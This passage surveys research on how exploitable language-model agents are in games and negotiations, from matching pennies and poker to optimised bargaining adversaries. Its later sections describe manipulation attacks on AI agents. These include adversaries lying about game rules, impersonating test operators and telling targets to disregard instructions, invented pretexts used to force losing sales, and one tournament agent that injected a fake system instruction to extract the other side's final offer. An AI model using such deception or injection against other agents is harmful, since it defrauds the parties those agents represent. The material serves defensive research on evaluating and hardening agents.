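With a multiplier of 2, Gemma, playing as Row, picked the first-listed option in all 1,440 replies, and the other five models did so in at least 96 percent of theirs. Their play still seemed correct, because both players should mix equally at this multiplier and each model's share of Top was within about one percentage point of one half. The shares were that close only because Foster listed Top first in half of the prompts. An opponent who knew the order of the options could have predicted almost every choice.

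### Finding the equilibrium and then picking one action

Foster read 68 of the replies for multipliers 4 and 8 in full. In all 16 from Gemma and all 12 from Qwen, the model calculated the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single action. Haiku did much the same in 20 replies as Column, although in three of them it made a mistake or didn't finish the calculation. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it would flip a coin in equilibrium, then added, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

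The argument for picking one action is partly sound, since a player loses nothing by choosing either action against an equilibrium opponent. But it tends to lead to the same action every time. Several Column replies chose Right because it has the larger equilibrium probability. With a multiplier of 8, this means playing Right every time instead of with probability 7/8.

Haiku and Gemma did vary as Column. They chose Left in roughly 15 to 19 percent of replies at the two higher multipliers, where the equilibrium frequencies are 25 and 12.5 percent. The choice varied because some replies broke the tie by choosing Right for its larger probability, while others chose Left because it gave the two players more in total. An opponent would find this variation as hard to predict as a deliberate coin toss, but nothing keeps it at the equilibrium frequency.

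Gemini reasoned inconsistently between roles. As Row, it usually judged that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would try for the large prize, and chose Right every time at the two higher multipliers. If two copies of Gemini played each other with a multiplier of 8, Row would therefore nearly always earn *u*, little more than half of its equilibrium payoff of 1.875*u*.

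### Following stated probabilities

In the other task, the prompt told the model to choose a named letter with a given probability, such as 1/4, and a second letter otherwise. There were no prizes and no opponent. Foster used nine probabilities from 1/100 to 99/100. When the models reasoned first, Qwen, Gemma, Haiku and Gemini always chose the likelier letter if the probabilities were unequal. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840. A model following the instructions would have chosen it about 17 percent of the time.

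Language models draw each piece of text at random, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a model's last word is nearly certain by the time it has reasoned its way to an answer. Qwen's average error across the nine probabilities rose from 9.1 percentage points when it answered immediately to 18.4 when it reasoned first.

Raising the *temperature*, which makes a model choose less likely words more often, doesn't reliably help either. It pushes the probability of each choice towards one half, whatever the correct probability is. When Gemma answered immediately as Column with a multiplier of 8, raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1.5 increased how often it chose Left from 28.1 to 31.7 percent, further from the correct 12.5 percent.

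Foster also had the models make ten decisions in a row with a record of their earlier choices. When the stated probability was one half, five of the six models chose the named letter between 49 and 55 percent of the time. They did this by alternating, switching letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas independent draws would produce an even split in about 12 of 48.

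The overall frequency was then right, but each choice made the next one predictable. If a model alternated like this in matching pennies with a multiplier of 2, an opponent who predicted 90 percent of its choices would earn 1.9*u* per round instead of 1.5*u*. A test that compares only frequencies would miss this weakness.

### Which models use a random-number tool

Foster then offered the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1, without advice on how to use it. In the task with stated probabilities, the models used the tool in over 99 percent of decisions, and their errors fell to about what sampling noise alone would produce. A typical rule was to choose the named letter if the number was below that letter's stated probability. An outside source of randomness therefore largely fixes the second ability.

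In the game, each model chose whether to use the tool and what probability to apply. The table shows play with a multiplier of 8.

| Model | Top as Row, no tool | Top as Row, tool offered | Left as Column, no tool | Left as Column, tool offered | Decisions that used the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 95.0% | 55.0% | 16.7% | 10.6% | 99% |
| Luna | 97.5% | 58.3% | 23.1% | 15.6% | 85% |
| Nemotron | 96.9% | 52.8% | 46.9% | 30.6% | 93% |
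| Qwen | 99.4% | 73.7% | 1.6% | 8.5% | 56% |
| Gemini | 98.9% | 78.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 38% |
| Gemma | 99.7% | 99.0% | 14.7% | 9.0% | 2% |
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% | |

Gemma used the tool in 98 percent of decisions when the multiplier was 2 and the options looked equally good. With a multiplier of 8, it almost never did, because its reasoning had already favoured one action. Gemini and Qwen also used the tool less as the prize grew. Nemotron kept using it but applied the wrong probability as Column, playing Left more than twice as often as it should.

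Owners can avoid both problems if they know the right probabilities. Foster suggests giving the model the probabilities along with the tool. But in a negotiation or an auction, the owner may have no way to calculate them.

### Estimating what an opponent could gain

To measure how much an opponent could profit, Foster randomly split the replies to each prompt into two halves. He used one half to choose the opponent's best fixed action, then calculated what that action would have earned against the other half. The result is the opponent's gain over its equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all versions of the game.

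Using the same replies for both steps would bias the estimate upward, just as picking the strongest of several trained adversaries does. If Row tosses a fair coin ten times, an opponent who chooses an action after seeing the results would appear to gain about 8 percent on average, although the true gain is zero.

| Model | Opponent's gain, no tool | 95% interval | Opponent's gain, tool offered | 95% interval |
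|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 56.2% | 53.4 to 59.0 | 13.7% | 10.1 to 17.3 |
| Haiku | 25.8% | 20.1 to 31.4 | −1.5% | −7.3 to 4.3 |
| Gemma | 24.1% | 21.3 to 26.9 | 11.1% | 8.9 to 13.3 |
| Luna | 23.6% | 17.9 to 29.3 | 3.7% | −1.9 to 9.3 |
| Qwen | 21.5% | 20.2 to 22.8 | 3.9% | 2.1 to 5.8 |
| Gemini | 15.9% | 13.3 to 18.5 | 6.6% | 4.0 to 9.2 |

Without the tool, an opponent could profit from every model. With it, four models remained exploitable, but the opponent's gains against Haiku and Luna were too small to distinguish from zero.

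Haiku and Luna may still be exploitable. Foster had only ten replies per prompt for the commercial models and used five of them to choose the opponent's action, so the choice can easily be wrong. If Row plays Top 60 percent of the time, a best response gains 6.7 percent. An opponent who follows the majority of five replies gains only 2.4 percent on average, and one who has seen twenty replies gains 4.2 percent. The method therefore understates exploitability more for the commercial models than for the open-weight ones. With the tool available, Foster's bounds on the gain of an opponent who knows the exact probabilities are 0 to 14.3 percent for Haiku and 0 to 18.5 percent for Luna.

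The estimates also assume that the opponent knows which prompt the model received, including the order of the options. This is plausible for a product whose prompt never changes.

### The opponent's gain and the target's loss

With a multiplier of 2, the payoffs in every cell add up to 3*u*, so the target loses whatever the opponent gains. The game is general-sum at higher multipliers, and the target's loss can differ widely from the opponent's gain.

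If Row always picks Top when the multiplier is 8, Column's best response is Right, which earns Column 2*u* instead of 1.5*u*, a gain of a third. Row's payoff falls from 1.875*u* to *u*, a loss of 47 percent, so measuring Column's gain would underestimate the damage to Row.

The measure can also overstate the damage. With the tool, Nemotron as Column played Left 30.6 percent of the time. Row's best response is Top, which earns Row about 3.14*u*, 68 percent more than in equilibrium. But Nemotron would then earn about 1.69*u*, 13 percent more than it would in equilibrium. The same happens on a smaller scale with a multiplier of 4. A rough calculation from the average shares suggests that these two cases account for nearly all of Nemotron's 13.7 percent, the highest figure of any model with the tool.

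Gemma's figure of 11.1 percent comes mostly from playing Top as Row. In that role, it would lose 41 percent of its equilibrium payoff to a best response with a multiplier of 4 and 46 percent with a multiplier of 8. With a multiplier of 8, Gemma would earn less than Nemotron against a best response in either role, although an owner who compared only the opponents' gains would prefer Gemma.

Even the equilibrium strategy doesn't protect Row in this game. When Row plays Top half the time, Column earns 1.5*u* from either action, so it can always play Right without earning less, which leaves Row with only 1.5*u*. To guarantee 1.875*u*, Row has to play Top one time in eight. Column can answer with Left and earn 25 percent more than in equilibrium, but Row loses nothing. An owner therefore needs to know the target's own payoff against a best response as well as the opponent's gain.

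### How far the results reach

Foster calculated the gains from stored replies, without having an opponent play against the models, and designed this analysis after reading the replies. It remains open whether an opponent that adapts during play would find these weaknesses, and how the models would respond if it did. The players also couldn't exchange messages, so the results don't cover persuasion.

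Predictability can matter when an owner runs many copies of a model, because the copies repeat the same decision many times. Even with the tool available, two copies of Gemma playing Row with a multiplier of 8 chose the same action 98 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent in equilibrium. The prompt described a single meeting with a stranger, so a model's developer could object that it gave no reason to be unpredictable. That objection is reasonable for one isolated decision, since a predictable choice loses nothing if the other side can't predict it.

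The six models are fairly small, and larger ones might do better. Some may have recognised the experiment. Gemini's reasoning named Goeree or Holt in 42 percent of its Row replies when the multiplier was 4, so its choices could partly reflect training data about the original study. Foster also cites a 2025 study by Silva in which models could state the equilibrium of matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors but failed to play it.

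### Language models at cards

Poker and similar games add hidden cards and several rounds of decisions. Studies of language models in these games mostly report winnings, and a few measure how far a model's play is from an equilibrium. Li and colleagues calculate exploitability, as does *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), but both do so for algorithms developed with the help of language models. Those figures don't measure how exploitable a language model would be if it chose the moves itself.

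*Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) compared the play of three open models of 12 to 14 billion parameters with an equilibrium strategy at every decision in five small games, including Kuhn poker, Leduc Hold'em and Liar's Dice. The models ran at temperature zero, so each always gave its most probable answer. One of them, OLMo, took the same action in Kuhn poker whatever card it held, so its bets revealed nothing about its card, but it also played its worst card the same way as its best.

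This result depended heavily on the settings. Kingston and colleagues tested 46 combinations of model, game and opponent. The model never varied its action in 16 of them, but that number fell to 5 when they raised the temperature to 0.2. With an earlier prompt, OLMo did vary its play in Kuhn poker. An exploitability figure would therefore apply only to the exact setup tested.

Kingston and colleagues also asked the models how likely each of the opponent's possible hidden cards was. On average, the answers were further from the correct probabilities than those of a player who ignores everything the opponent does. The models' actions also didn't always follow from these answers. Where its play responded to the situation at all, Qwen2.5 chose a best response to its own stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than chance, and OLMo slightly less often than chance. *How Far Are LLMs from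 Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "knowing-doing gap". In one example, a small model reasoned that it should fold a weak hand and then raised.

Kingston and colleagues acknowledge that distance from an equilibrium is not the same as exploitability. In the High/Low game, for example, bluffing too rarely is twice as exploitable as bluffing too often by the same margin.

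Other studies report winnings against chosen opponents. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) matched language models against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to an equilibrium in two-player no-limit hold'em. They used a statistical correction for luck that reduces the number of hands needed tenfold. All the models did far worse than the program. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) reports that the best model, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, lost about 160 mbb/g.

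Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 computer poker competition, lost 194 mbb/g to GTO Wizard AI, so GPT-5.3, the best language model, looks about as strong as Slumbot. But local best response won about 4,000 mbb/g from the 2016 version of Slumbot, so the language model could also lose far more than 160 mbb/g to an opponent that looked for its weaknesses.

Smaller samples are even less informative. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), each model played 100 hands against Slumbot. A model with 4 billion parameters won 1.5 big blinds per hand, and GPT-5 lost 0.7. The small model's margin is about eight times GTO Wizard AI's margin over Slumbot, so it almost certainly reflects luck. Dai and colleagues ran 100 games for each pairing. In Leduc Hold'em, GPT-4o lost only 8 chips in total to an equilibrium program, but a single game can be worth up to 14 chips, so this is no evidence that GPT-4o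 plays close to an equilibrium.

In *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), six language models played one another over 5,000 hands. The winner, Gemini-3-flash, earned 31.8 chips per hand, but the standard deviation between tables was 42.4. The result is noisy and also depends on the weaknesses of the other five models.

Dewey and colleagues also report only win rates and money for the language models that played Liar's Poker against their agent Solly. But they describe GPT-4.1 and o3 as bidding according to fixed calculations and assuming that nobody else was bluffing, so the models' bids revealed what they held. Dewey and colleagues expect that human players who noticed this would win easily, but they didn't test it.

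Measuring a language model's exploitability in a small card game would be feasible. Leduc Hold'em has 936 information sets, so collecting 200 replies from a model at each one, including those it rarely reaches in its own games, would take 187,200 replies. That is about half as many as Kingston and colleagues collected from each model in their main runs. As in Foster's method, researchers could calculate the best response from half of the replies and score it on the other half.

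## Exploitability in negotiations

Measuring exploitability in a negotiation requires choosing what to count as a loss. In a two-player zero-sum game, the opponent who wins the most also makes the target lose the most, and the game value gives a single baseline for measuring the loss. Neither is true of a negotiation, because both sides can gain from a deal, many different deals are stable, and an opponent may want to profit from the target or simply to harm it.

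### Dividing 100 when each side needs 30

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, test language models on a bargaining game that makes these problems easy to see. (They are not the team that attacked KataGo.) Two players have up to ten turns to agree on how to divide 100 units, and they can send each other any messages. Each player has a private cost of 30, which they pay only if they make a deal. A player who gets a share of *u* therefore earns *u* − 30, and any deal earns the two players 40 in total. Without a deal, each player earns zero, which is their *outside option*, or what they get by walking away.

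The zero-sum method measures the worst result that any opponent can force. The target can guarantee zero by refusing every share below 30, and no strategy guarantees more, because the opponent can refuse every deal. By this definition, any agent that never accepts less than 30 has an exploitability of zero, even one that always settles for 31 and lets the opponent keep 39 of the 40 units.

Comparing the target's result with an equilibrium doesn't solve the problem, because the target's equilibrium payoff can be anything from 0 to 40. Suppose one player insists on 69 and the other accepts any share of at least 31. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium and its NashConv is zero. The same is true of every division that gives both players at least 30. If both players insist on 90, they never make a deal, and that is an equilibrium too.

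Most contracts also include terms other than the price. In the notation of Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, slightly simplified, the buyer and seller earn

$$U_b=V-p+b(T),\qquad U_s=p-C+s(T),$$

where *V* is what the basic item is worth to the buyer, *C* is the seller's cost, *p* is the price, and *b*(*T*) and *s*(*T*) are the values that each side places on the other terms. The price cancels when the two payoffs are added, so haggling over it only moves money from one side to the other. Other terms can increase the total. If next-day delivery is worth 10 to the buyer and costs the seller 2, agreeing on it creates 8 units to share. An agent can therefore do badly without anyone exploiting it, because both sides may overlook such a term. Liu and colleagues tested five models on a scale that rewards contracts with a high joint value and quick agreement, and the best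 of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 42.3 out of 100.

The adversary's aim also matters. Suppose one tactic always gets the target to accept a share of 25, while a bolder lie gets it to accept nothing one time in three and to walk away otherwise. The milder tactic earns the adversary 45 per negotiation and costs the target 5. The bolder lie earns the adversary only about 23 but costs the target 10. An adversary who wants money will choose the milder tactic, and one who wants to hurt the target will choose the lie. A business rival might even prefer to prevent a deal. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, tested both motives in a six-party negotiation by prompting some agents to maximise their own score and others to block any deal. Both kinds of agent made the group's results worse.

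### Three ways to measure the loss

The simplest measure is the target's *loss below its outside option*. If the target earns less on average than it would by walking away, the owner would have been better off without the agent. This measure requires knowing only the target's own costs, not what deal would be fair. But it doesn't count poor deals that are still better than walking away, or good deals that the target missed, so an agent that refuses every offer gets a perfect score.

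An analyst can instead compare the target's earnings with a *reference split*, such as half of the largest joint surplus available. If that surplus is *Z*, and the target and adversary earn *u*<sub>T</sub> and *u*<sub>A</sub>, the target's shortfall has two parts:

$$\frac Z2-u_T=\frac{Z-u_T-u_A}{2}+\frac{u_A-u_T}{2}.$$

The target's shortfall from an equal split of the available surplus has two parts. The first is half the surplus that neither player received, because they failed to agree or chose poor terms. The second is half the difference between the adversary's earnings and the target's. If the target walks away from a deal worth 40 units, its shortfall is 20, all from lost surplus. If it accepts 1 unit while the adversary gets 39, its shortfall is 19, all from the unequal division.

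Someone has to choose the reference, though, and reasonable choices can differ widely. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues score agreements by the sum of the parties' utilities, by their product and by the utility of whoever does worst. When two players divide 100, the product and the minimum both favour an even split, and the sum favours no deal over any other. The three rules disagree in a small market designed by Huang, Payne and colleagues, in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*. A seller has ten coffee beans and values each at \$4, while a buyer has \$30 and values each bean at \$8. If they can trade any whole number of beans, the rules select these deals:

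| Rule | Deal | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 10 beans for \$30 | \$50 | −\$10 |
| Largest sum without a loss for either side | 7 beans for \$28 to \$30 | \$26 to \$28 | \$0 to \$2 |
| Largest product of gains | 6 beans for \$30 | \$18 | \$6 |
| Largest minimum gain | 5 beans for \$30 | \$10 | \$10 |

The largest sum requires the seller to lose money, because the buyer can't afford ten beans at the seller's cost. A seller who sold six beans for \$30 would have no shortfall under the product rule and a \$4 shortfall under the minimum rule.

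The remaining measure is the *adversary's gain from optimisation*, which is how much more the adversary earns from the target after searching for a better strategy. An analyst can calculate it without knowing the target's costs or choosing a fair division. But it depends on how much the adversary earned before the search. If an ordinary opponent already takes nearly everything, searching can add little, so the most exploitable targets may look safe. It also doesn't measure the target's loss, which can be much larger or smaller than the adversary's gain, as in the version of matching pennies with one large prize.

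### Selecting an adversary by profit alone

Wang and colleagues guide the search only by the adversary's profit, and nobody judges whether a message is deceptive or labels it as an attack. GPT-5.2 plays the adversary in every test, starting with an ordinary prompt that describes the game and asks it to maximise its own payoff. In each of five rounds, the search writes three variations of each prompt, has each variation play the target several times and keeps the four prompts with the highest average profit. It therefore tries at most 60 prompts for each target and game.

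After the search, the original prompt and the best new one each played 20 fresh episodes against the same target, so the scores don't include the luck that helped the new prompt get selected. The table shows average results for the division of 100. The last two columns show the target's loss after the search, relative to an even split of 20 each.

| Target | Adversary before search | Adversary after search | Adversary's gain | Target's loss below outside option | Target's shortfall from an even split |
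|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | 44.50 | 25.00 | 45.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | 43.45 | 24.45 | 44.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | 36.35 | 17.85 | 37.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | 33.25 | 15.25 | 35.25 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | 21.15 | 2.40 | 22.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | 18.85 | 13.10 | 33.10 |

With the original prompt, the adversary earned about half of the 40 units from every target. After the search, it earned 65 from GPT-OSS-120B by taking 95 of the 100 units. The target accepted the remaining 5 units against a cost of 30, a loss of 25 that it could have avoided by refusing.

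The adversary gained the least against GPT-5.2 because GPT-5.2 sometimes refused to make a deal, but GPT-5.2 still lost more than five times as much as Kimi-K2. Every deal is worth 40 to the two players combined and every refusal is worth zero, so the sum of their average payoffs shows how often they agreed. For the other five targets, the sum is exactly 40, so they agreed every time. For GPT-5.2, it is 39.10 − 13.10 = 26, so they agreed in 13 of the 20 episodes. In those 13 deals, the adversary earned about 60 on average and GPT-5.2 lost about 20. These terms were much worse for GPT-5.2 than the ones Kimi-K2 accepted.

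The published margins of error support this reading. For GPT-5.2, the 95 percent interval extends 13.8 either side of the adversary's earnings after the search, 39.10, which is about what 13 deals worth 60 each and seven refusals would produce. The intervals are all centred on these earnings, but the caption wrongly labels them as intervals for the increase in earnings. For GPT-OSS-120B, the increase is 44.5 and the interval runs from 65 to 65. The table for the other games has the same mistake. The increases are still large compared with the sampling noise in nearly every case.

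### Auctions, trades and shared projects

The same search raised the adversary's profit in three other games. In the auction, two bidders each value an item at 30, and the one with the higher sealed bid wins and pays that bid. In the trade, the adversary values the item at 80 and buys it from a seller whose cost is 40. In the shared project, both players value the project at 70, and it goes ahead if their contributions total at least 100. The table gives the adversary's average earnings before and after the search.

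| Target | Auction | Trade | Shared project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.2 → 29.2 | 29.1 → 60.3 | 14.5 → 70.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5 → 20.5 | 25.7 → 48.8 | 21.0 → 45.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 6.8 → 24.1 | 24.6 → 48.5 | 17.3 → 39.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 9.2 → 27.6 | 24.8 → 45.3 | 16.0 → 37.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 4.5 → 27.4 | 19.7 → 40.5 | 19.8 → 30.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.6 → 16.8 | 17.9 → 36.8 | 16.5 → 31.3 |

In the trade and the shared project, the two players can earn at most 40 together, so a target loses money on average if the adversary earns more than that. Five targets lost money in the trade, although Kimi-K2's result is within the margin of error, and two did in the project. The worst case was GPT-OSS-120B in the shared project, where the adversary earned the full 70. The adversary must have contributed nothing while the target paid at least 100 for something worth 70.

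Measuring loss against the outside option can miss exploitation, as GPT-5.2's result shows. In the trade, the adversary earned 36.8 from GPT-5.2. If the two agreed every time, GPT-5.2 still gained about 3 more than it would have by walking away, so it had no loss by this measure, even though it kept less than a tenth of the surplus.

Two of the yardsticks don't work well in the auction. A losing bidder pays nothing, so a target that bids zero never falls below its outside option, however cheaply the adversary wins. Comparing the target with an equilibrium doesn't reveal a loss either. If both bidders knew that the item was worth 30 to each of them, competition would push both bids up to about 30 and leave neither with a profit. When the target bids zero, the adversary's extra profit comes from the seller. The target has still missed an opportunity, since a slightly higher bid would have won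 it the item for almost nothing. The adversary's gain does show that something is wrong, but how it ranks the targets depends on how much the adversary earned before the search. Kimi-K2 has the largest gain in the auction, 22.9, mainly because the adversary started out so badly against it. After the search, the adversary earned more against GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.6.

### What the profitable messages had in common

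Wang and colleagues grouped the adversary's messages by similarity and found 21 kinds across the four games. Some were ordinary hard bargaining, such as opening with an extreme offer, claiming to be in a hurry or asking for the other side's lowest price. In others, the adversary lied about the situation by pretending to speak for an official or for the people running the test, threatening invented penalties or misdescribing how the game converts shares into payoffs.

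The researchers emphasise that the adversary didn't mainly rely on *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions to a model in text the model is supposed to treat as information. Their examples make this less clear, because in those for six of the 21 groups, the adversary tells the target to disregard its earlier instructions or strategy. The grouping also covers every message from the optimised adversary, including harmless ones such as an offer to split evenly, so it doesn't show which tactics caused the losses.

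Exploitability covers only what the rules allow, which is harder to determine when players can send any text. A false statement about the rules is as legal as a low offer, so the target's weakness to it counts as exploitability.

These results are lower bounds on what an adversary could earn, and the search was small. An attacker who tried more than 60 prompts, or used a different model, might earn more. The games are also simpler than most real purchases, and each used only one set of costs and values.

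### Rules written from the losing episodes

Wang and colleagues then tried to protect the targets. They collected the episodes in which a target ended with less than its outside option or the adversary won the auction for very little. They gave these episodes to the target model, which summarised its recurring mistakes as a short list of rules. They added the rules to the target's prompt and had it play the same adversary again.

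In the division of 100, every target went from an average loss to an average profit relative to its outside option. The profits ranged from 1.55 for MiniMax-M2.5 to 9.30 for GPT-5.2. However, the hardened targets still averaged between 10.7 and 18.5 units less than they would have got from an even split. GPT-5.2's average of 9.30 could mean that it accepted poor terms every time, or that it got an even split in just under half of the episodes and walked away from the rest. An owner would probably want to respond differently in the two cases.

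Qwen3-32B seems to have accepted poor terms. Its average rose by 29.45 after hardening, with a published interval of zero width. Its results before hardening varied, so the interval apparently reflects only the hardened episodes. If so, the target earned exactly 5 of the 40 units in each of those episodes, and the adversary still took the other 35. The interval for GPT-5.2 is also too narrow to include the variation caused by its seven refusals. The improvements are large enough that they would still hold with wider intervals.

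A more serious limitation is that the hardened targets were tested against the same adversary that had produced the losing episodes. KataGo's developers similarly trained it to resist one attack, but a retrained adversary beat it again. Wang and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that most hardened targets also do well against a newly optimised adversary, and that a minority need further rounds of training. They give no figures, so the size of the remaining weakness is unknown.

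### Thirty thousand implausible pretexts

Huang and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, looked for strategies that a human tester would be unlikely to try. They suspected that models learn to resist the manipulation that works on people, because it appears in training data and testers think of it. They cite a Wall Street Journal report about an AI system running a vending machine. Journalists got it to give away snacks by inventing business reasons and fabricating documents, where a human shopkeeper would have refused.

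Huang and colleagues gave a language model 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many of them unrelated to bargaining, and asked it to turn each into about a dozen negotiating strategies, which produced around 30,000 in total. Typical strategies involve a made-up emergency, an imaginary treaty or a technical reason why the buyer's software can't pay more. GPT-5 then played the buyer in the coffee bean market, using these strategies against three sellers over five turns. They counted a loss whenever a seller accepted less than \$4 per bean, which is what the beans were worth to that seller.

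Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss in 0.2 percent of negotiations, GPT-5 in 0.5 percent and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, in 17.1 percent. When GPT-5 played against itself for 1,000 rounds without the strategies, neither side made a losing deal. If the loss rate without them were 0.5 percent, the chance of 1,000 rounds without a losing deal would be less than 1 percent, so the strategies probably made a difference for GPT-5. Huang and colleagues don't report a similar baseline for the other two sellers, so some of Qwen3-4B's losses may have occurred because it bargains badly with anyone.

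These rates are averages over the strategies, most of which failed against the two stronger sellers. An attacker would instead repeat whichever strategy worked best. If each of the 30,000 strategies were tried once, a rate of 0.5 percent would mean about 150 losing deals. It could be that every strategy works one time in 200, in which case repeating a successful one gains the attacker little, or that 150 strategies work every time, in which case an attacker who found one could make GPT-5 sell at a loss in every negotiation. Running the 150 successful strategies again would distinguish these cases. Without that test, we can't tell from the published rates which of the three models is the least exploitable.

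The count also leaves out every deal above \$4, even those that gave the buyer nearly all the surplus. A loss of a few cents counts the same as a loss of nearly everything, which Qwen3-4B sometimes suffered.

Huang and colleagues report that the models held firm against familiar tactics, including extreme opening offers and appeals to authority, but Wang and colleagues found both tactics among the profitable adversary's messages. The two studies used different models and games, but how they chose the messages may matter more. Wang and colleagues revised each prompt repeatedly against one target, while Huang and colleagues generated their strategies in advance. A familiar tactic may fail in its standard form but work when tailored to the target. If so, strange messages are not the only way to find a weakness.

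### Training a small model to exploit a larger one

An adversary can also learn by updating its weights instead of its prompt. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to bargain against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning effort.

The game lasts ten rounds. In each round, the players privately receive different hands from rock, paper and scissors and have ten coins to divide. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange one message each, then both state how many coins they want. If the claims add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. At the end of each round, it reveals the hands and claims, so players can punish a lie in later rounds.

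The best joint result is for both players to be honest and give all the coins to whoever values them more. Each then earns 50 per round on average. If both always claim all ten coins, each gets five and earns 27.5 on average. No strategy can guarantee more than 27.5, because the opponent can always claim ten. A greedy player is therefore unexploitable in the sense that it has the best possible guarantee, but two greedy players lose almost half of what they could have earned. This can't happen in a zero-sum game, because there are no joint gains to lose.

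After about 50 training steps, the small model began to earn more and GPT-OSS-120B less. Among other tricks, the small model learned to misstate which hand beats which so that it could claim the coins with a losing hand. GPT-OSS-120B often accepted these false claims, and in a published example it reasoned about the arithmetic without considering whether the other player was lying. Each training run took about 56 hours on a single graphics processor. Training against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, gave a similar result for about \$300 in usage fees, but the researchers ran that experiment only once.

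They then trained other models to resist this kind of exploitation while still cooperating. Ordinary reinforcement learning wouldn't do, because models trained that way in self-play became greedy in every game tested. The researchers instead used a method called Advantage Alignment. An *advantage* is the amount by which a result exceeds what the player would otherwise have expected. If *A*<sub>t</sub> is the agent's own advantage in round *t* and *B*<sub>t</sub> is the other player's, the method reinforces the agent's action in proportion to

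$$A_t+\beta\gamma B_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k.$$

The sum covers the agent's own advantages so far, and γ, a number below 1, gives recent rounds more weight. A positive sum means the agent has been doing well, and training then favours actions that also help the other player. If the sum is negative, training favours actions that hurt the other player. The constant β sets the strength of this effect. With β at zero, every training run ended in greedy play.

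| Agent | Average with a copy of itself | Average against a greedy opponent | Greedy opponent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to maximise the joint result | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Against greedy opponents, agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned only 1.3 less per round than the best possible guarantee. They also earned far more playing each other than greedy agents did. When Piche and colleagues froze these agents and trained a new opponent to exploit them, the opponent learned to cooperate, which was more profitable because the agents punish greed and reward fair play.

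That makes the agents robust against an opponent that tries to maximize its own earnings, but one that tries to harm them has no reason to cooperate and could claim all ten coins every round. Even a selfish opponent should stop cooperating in the last round, when punishment is no longer possible. If the target holds the winning hand in that round and the opponent claims all ten coins instead of none, the opponent gains 5 and the target loses 50. A learner that seeks only profit has little incentive to discover this move, despite the target's large loss.

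Piche and colleagues tested robustness only by experiment, against greedy opponents and one kind of learner, and note that a worst-case guarantee is hard to define in general-sum games. Two of the eight training runs still ended in greedy play. When they tried the method on a model from another family without adjusting the settings, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

### A tournament that rewarded warmth

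The largest set of negotiations between AI agents seems to give a different result. In February 2025, a team led by Michelle Vaccaro at MIT invited people from more than 40 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents. The agents then held over 180,000 negotiations with one another about the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), published in PNAS in 2026, reports that agents with warm prompts did better on all the main measures. Agents with dominant prompts were especially good at claiming value for themselves, but their conversations tended to be longer, and longer conversations more often ended without a deal.

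One entrant told its agent to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. According to MIT Sloan (2026), other agents walked away from it so often that it claimed little value. Another agent was told to build rapport like a therapist and then use what it had learned to get the best possible terms. It reached deals and did well from them, so an agent can be friendly and still drive a hard bargain.

These are average scores against the agents that entered, and they don't contradict the experiments with optimised adversaries. An agent's average profit is the share of talks that end in a deal multiplied by its profit per deal. In the division of 100, demands that earn the adversary 60 are more profitable than a guaranteed even split if the target accepts more than one time in three. GPT-5.2 accepted about two times in three. An agent given one ruthless prompt for every opponent will often meet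 agents that refuse its demands, while an adversary tuned to one target can learn how much that target will concede.

Even without such tuning, aggression can be profitable despite frequent refusals. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and agents built on Bayesian statistics in the same bargaining games. The Bayesian agents made aggressive proposals that the others frequently rejected, but they still earned the most. Rejection does less harm when the players can go on trading afterwards than when it ends the talks. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the tournament's organisers, suggests that warmth may also count for less when one side has such poor alternatives that it will keep negotiating regardless.

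One agent in the tournament, Inject+Voss, behaved like an adversary. It sent a message disguised as a system instruction that asked the other agent to list all its planned offers, including the final one, and promised that the other side would not see them. It then rejected anything worse than that final offer. Inject+Voss was among the best agents at claiming value, but its opponents rated the experience poorly, placing it in the bottom 12 percent on that measure. The overall ranking combined the two measures, so these low ratings reduced its rank.

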